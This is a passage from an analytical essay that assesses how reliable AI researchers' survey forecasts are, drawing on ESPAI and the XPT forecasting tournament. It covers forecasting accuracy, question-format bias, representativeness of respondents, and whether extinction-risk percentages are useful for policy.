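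This comparison should favor the earlier dates, because it includes only milestones that AI had reached by 2023. Including laundry and Angry Birds would favor later dates. The format made almost no difference for the Putnam competition, since the median answer in the years format was 35 years and the combined forecast was 34. The years format would look better if HLMI arrived soon, but so would any other method that produced earlier forecasts.

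### Experts and superforecasters in the tournament

XPT participants, who made their forecasts in 2022, also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these were about results that AI systems have since achieved. Three were results on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025.

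| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so together they may provide little more evidence than one question would.

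Experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters because they were more optimistic about technology in general, not because they understood AI better. They also expected faster progress than superforecasters on climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

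Across all the scored questions, experts working in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The group's median was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, as one would expect if people's errors partly cancel, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

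### What short-term accuracy says about extinction

The tournament's more accurate short-run forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, so choosing the most accurate forecasters would not settle whether the chance of extinction is closer to 0.1% or 10%. The four AI questions were about what AI systems can do, but a forecast of extinction also depends on whether people can control those systems, how governments respond and how much damage a failure would cause.

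Late forecasts for AI capabilities have only a limited effect on ESPAI's extinction figures. The general item is conditional on HLMI existing, so HLMI's arrival date need not change the answer. The date matters more for the 100-year question, because HLMI might not arrive in time to cause a catastrophe. In 2023 the average respondent gave HLMI about an 80% chance of arriving within roughly 90 years. If all the risk came from HLMI and respondents became certain that it would arrive in time, the mean of 14.4% would rise to at most 14.4% / 0.8 = 18%. An early arrival could raise the risk further by leaving less time to prepare, but the record on milestones can't show by how much.

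The record does give a reason to distrust exact percentages. In 2022, respondents gave eight of 32 milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. People who put such low probabilities on things that were about to happen, or already had, may not be able to distinguish a 5% risk from a 1% or 15% one. These errors don't show that extinction is also more likely than respondents say, since underestimating what machines can do is different from underestimating the harm they will cause.

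More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will be evidence about timing, but even if the experts' forecast proves clearly better, that would not show that their 3% estimate for extinction was right.

ESPAI's data could be used to test more directly whether respondents who had thought more about HLMI made more accurate forecasts. In 2016, 39% of respondents said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 33% said "a little" or "very little". AI Impacts could compare the two groups' forecasts for milestones that AI has since reached or clearly missed. If those who had thought more were no more accurate, their answers might still reflect considered beliefs, but there would be less reason to give those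 answers extra weight.

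## Forecast of events or measure of opinion in the field

Scientific American reports that headlines about the 2023 results were all variations on researchers seeing a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Readers can take the 5% figure as a forecast, like a 5% chance of rain, or as an opinion poll. A researcher's 5% could be a poor forecast and still accurately show that the researcher is not sure AI will be safe. Many answers are rough guesses, and how much that matters therefore depends on what people use them for.

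### How people interpret the answers

Grace defends the survey partly as a way to refute the idea that nobody in AI is worried, but in AI Impacts' *FAQ* she also argues that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it is already betting on a guess about harms and benefits. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She would still rather see the numbers lead to "urgent more dedicated analysis" than have people act on the exact values.

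A former AI Impacts employee puts less weight on forecasting. The employee thinks the conflicting dates suggest that researchers aren't basing their answers on a self-consistent model of the future, but that knowing what researchers think is useful even if nobody expects them to be accurate.

Some AI researchers doubt that the survey is useful even as a measure of opinion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey emphasizes "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism, and that such vague notions distract from more urgent problems. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He doubts that most respondents perform a careful risk analysis, and they are not asked to back up their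 predictions. Grace replied that there should be at least one survey to find out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern.

Van Erven is right that the extinction questions don't describe how a catastrophe would happen, but some researchers have a mechanism in mind. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They expected AI agents to improve at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, until the agents worked as autonomous developers. Their predictions differed about what would happen next, and explaining how AI progress could become very fast only partly explains how it could lead to extinction. Interviews with 25 prominent researchers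 also can't show how many ESPAI respondents had thought this through.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can justify a specific probability of extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past cases are similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids with a physical model, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and government. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

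Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record would not help. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher under a logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under a squared-error rule. These figures assume that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, luck affects them almost equally, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. That is still far more than one person is likely to make, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to extinction.

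Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument would apply even if the average answer were accurate. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a survey average doesn't contain one. They conclude that policymakers should ignore aggregate numbers from surveys of researchers.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, treats the contradictions as a finding in themselves. He thinks the 2116 date for full automation of labor is meaningful only in comparison with other answers to similar wording. He keeps the 2047 date for HLMI, which he considers late but reasonable, because he believes researchers think more clearly about tasks. He also concludes that existential risk is a mainstream concern in the field. But choosing whichever answer seems reasonable makes the survey less useful as independent evidence, because a reader who expects slow progress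 could just as easily keep 2116 and discard 2047.

### Showing that concern is widespread

The survey answers don't have to be very reliable to refute the claim that nobody in AI is worried. In 2023, about 1,030 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation saw no danger, they would be nearly 6% of everyone AI Impacts reached.

The claim that most researchers put the risk at 5% or more also depends on the respondents being representative. In the sample, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If people with that view were about 1.4 times as likely as others to take part, the true share would be 50%. Response rates did differ by this much between demographic groups. Margaret Mitchell speculated in Scientific American that the survey attracted more junior people, and Grace and colleagues found that researchers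 with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate. But 59% of these highly cited respondents gave at least a 5% chance, so their low participation hardly affected the result.

Concern could still have affected who took part, although the vague invitation makes a large effect less likely. If only 10% of researchers would answer 10% or more, they would have to be 5.5 times as likely as others to take part to make up the 38% found in the sample. The survey is therefore very good evidence that a substantial minority gives such answers, and weaker evidence that a majority does.

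These calculations assume that a respondent's number reflects concern, which is doubtful for someone who wrote 5% only because the form required an answer. One way to check is to look at a question that doesn't ask for a percentage. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, and "plausible" may be an easy standard to meet. Even so, it would be surprising for over a third to agree if hardly anyone in the field took the danger seriously.

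Public warnings show that some prominent people are worried about AI. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But only a survey can estimate how common this view is among researchers who have said nothing in public.

### Tracking change between waves

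Comparisons over time can tolerate a biased question as long as the bias stays the same. Suppose the average answer in a given year is T + b, where T is what people would say in a neutral format and b is the number of years the format adds or takes away. Subtracting the 2023 answer from the 2022 answer gives (T₂₀₂₂ + b) − (T₂₀₂₃ + b) = T₂₀₂₂ − T₂₀₂₃, and the bias disappears. ESPAI's two formats for dating HLMI fit this well:

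| Format | Years until an even chance of HLMI, 2022 | 2023 | Change in years | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents give years | 29 | 17 | −12 | −41% |
| Respondents give percentages | 46 | 34 | −12 | −26% |
| Both combined | 37 | 24 | −13 | −35% |

Forecasts from the two formats were 17 years apart in both waves, so HLMI moved 12 years closer under each format, but the percentage change differed. If a format multiplied people's answers instead of adding a fixed number of years, the percentage changes would match and the changes in years would differ. Two waves are too few to show which kind of bias is present, but the direction of the change is the same in either case.

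Grace and colleagues point out that the 34 years from the later-dated format in 2023 is still less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. Forecasts moved towards earlier dates even in this comparison, which is biased against finding such a move.

The change also seems too large to come from inviting authors from four more venues. Among 2023 respondents, those who had published at the two original conferences and those who hadn't gave HLMI forecasts only about three months apart. Their forecasts for full automation of labor were about six years apart, compared with a 48-year change between waves. AI Impacts summarized the overall shift as "1-5 decades", a range that fairly reflects how much its size depends on the question.

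A habit of always giving the same timeline can't explain the shortening forecasts either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, though the evidence comes from a limited dataset. ESPAI's combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Respondents were not repeating one number, although the 2023 figure falls within the 15-to-25-year range.

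The trend shows that opinion changed, but not that HLMI became 13 years closer in 14 months. Researchers may have been correcting earlier forecasts, which many of the scored milestones suggest were too late, or overreacting to a year of exciting news.

Concern about extinction has no comparably clear trend, since the mean fell on the general item between 2022 and 2023 but not on the broad question. The fall can't be explained by dropouts alone, although they were more common in 2022, when only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the general item, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. Even if all 179 people missing in 2022 would have answered 0%, that year's mean would have dropped only from 14% to 14% × 559/738 = 10.6%, which is still above the 9% of 2023. Nobody has explained why the mean fell on one question but not the other.

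### Ranking worries

Survey answers can rank worries only if respondents use the scale in the same way for every item. Of ESPAI's eleven worrying scenarios, respondents most often chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information (86%). The next four were manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups making powerful tools (73%), authoritarian control of populations (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). With 1,345 respondents, false information's lead is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the last three listed here could easily be.

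Grace and colleagues acknowledge that "concern" is ambiguous, because a scenario can deserve concern for being likely, disastrous or both. Respondents who agree on all the facts can therefore rank the same harms differently. If one harm is 90% likely and another is 5% likely but a thousand times worse, a respondent who thinks mainly about likelihood will rank the first higher, while one who multiplies likelihood by severity will rank the second higher.

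Mowshowitz finds it absurd that deepfakes rank above runaway AI, and says he would be extremely concerned about a 10% chance of extinction. He suggests that respondents may express concern for social reasons, or may think only about today's AI when they see the word "concerning". A simpler explanation for part of the conflict is that the scenario question covered only the next thirty years, up to 2053, while the main extinction questions had no deadline. Someone who expects HLMI in 2060 can consistently give extinction a 10% chance and be more concerned about false information before 2053.

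Asking about likelihood and severity separately would avoid the first ambiguity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated the two separately for 24 risks, over three rounds in late 2025. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information. False information therefore remains prominent when people rate severity. But the study's examples of a catastrophe include both a million deaths and a financial loss of $100 billion, so a single rating can still cover very different harms.

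### Calculating costs and benefits

A cost–benefit analysis multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, so the probability needs to be roughly right. The mean suits this purpose better than the median, because the average expected loss across respondents depends on the mean. ESPAI's 2023 means range from 9% for extremely bad outcomes to 19.4% for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, so the choice of question alone can double the expected loss.

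Whether that matters depends on the decision. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk and would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. It would break even at a total risk of 1%, so it would be worth its cost at every ESPAI mean and median, but not at the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38%. If the policy had to lower the risk by a full percentage point, it would break even at 10%. A government's decision would then depend on the survey's wording, because the policy would be worth its cost at the broad question's mean of 16.2% but not at the general item's mean of 9%.

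The survey also doesn't measure how much a policy would reduce the risk. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains a colleague's case for mathematicians working on AI safety by noting that a 0.1% reduction in the probability of extinction would save over eight million lives in expectation. This figure depends on the size of the reduction, and ESPAI's 5% only sets an upper limit on that. If Gowers had meant 0.1% of a 5% risk, instead of 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be about 400,000.

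A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related problem. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to stop it, and compare that with the chance if people do. There is no similar baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development. ESPAI doesn't tell respondents which precautions to assume. If a researcher answers 5% because they expect strict regulation, that answer isn't a reason to oppose regulation.

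A single probability also hides how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. You therefore know that 1/6 of the sides have a star and 2/6 don't, but you don't know about the remaining 3/6. Your best estimate of the probability of rolling a star might be 1/3, the proportion among the sides you have seen, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6.

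An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. Another might be 0.1% certain that it will happen, 0.3% certain that it won't, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. Both would write 25%, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. Lohn recommends also asking experts, separately, how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. In ESPAI, these questions could help separate people who had weighed a lot of evidence from people who had almost none but still had to enter a number.

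Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Another reader objected that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high, and that people who distrust forecasts about extinction should be equally cautious about predicting that restrictions will backfire. The objection is sound, because although an unreliable 5% is a poor input for a calculation, replacing it with zero would also be a guess.

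### When the answers also fail as a measure of mood

If the answers are unreliable as forecasts, they do not necessarily measure how researchers feel about AI instead. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's article suggested that inconsistent answers show an "emotional affiliation" with a camp, such as people who think AI is basically good or people who think the existential risk is real. But loyalty to a camp should make people reject the other side's scenario, and many respondents did not. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance, and nearly half of the optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least that chance.

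Measuring mood requires stable wording, just as forecasting does. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave a median of about 50% on an adapted version of ESPAI's broad question, compared with 5% among researchers. The people, wording, answer format and date all differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from mood.

Surveys about the pace of AI are also hard to compare because they ask different questions. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may well have shifted, but the difference between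 the two figures doesn't measure that shift, because saying which speed would make you most optimistic is different from supporting a slowdown, and frontier development is only part of AI progress.

ESPAI's question about safety research is a better measure of opinion. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In 2023, AI Impacts tested the wording by giving a random half of respondents an extra example of safety research, about bias in AI models. The addition made no significant difference (p = 0.56). But the question asks about priority relative to the current level. If society already gave safety research more priority in 2023 than in 2016, people who wanted "more" in 2023 were asking for a higher level than people who gave the same answer in 2016.
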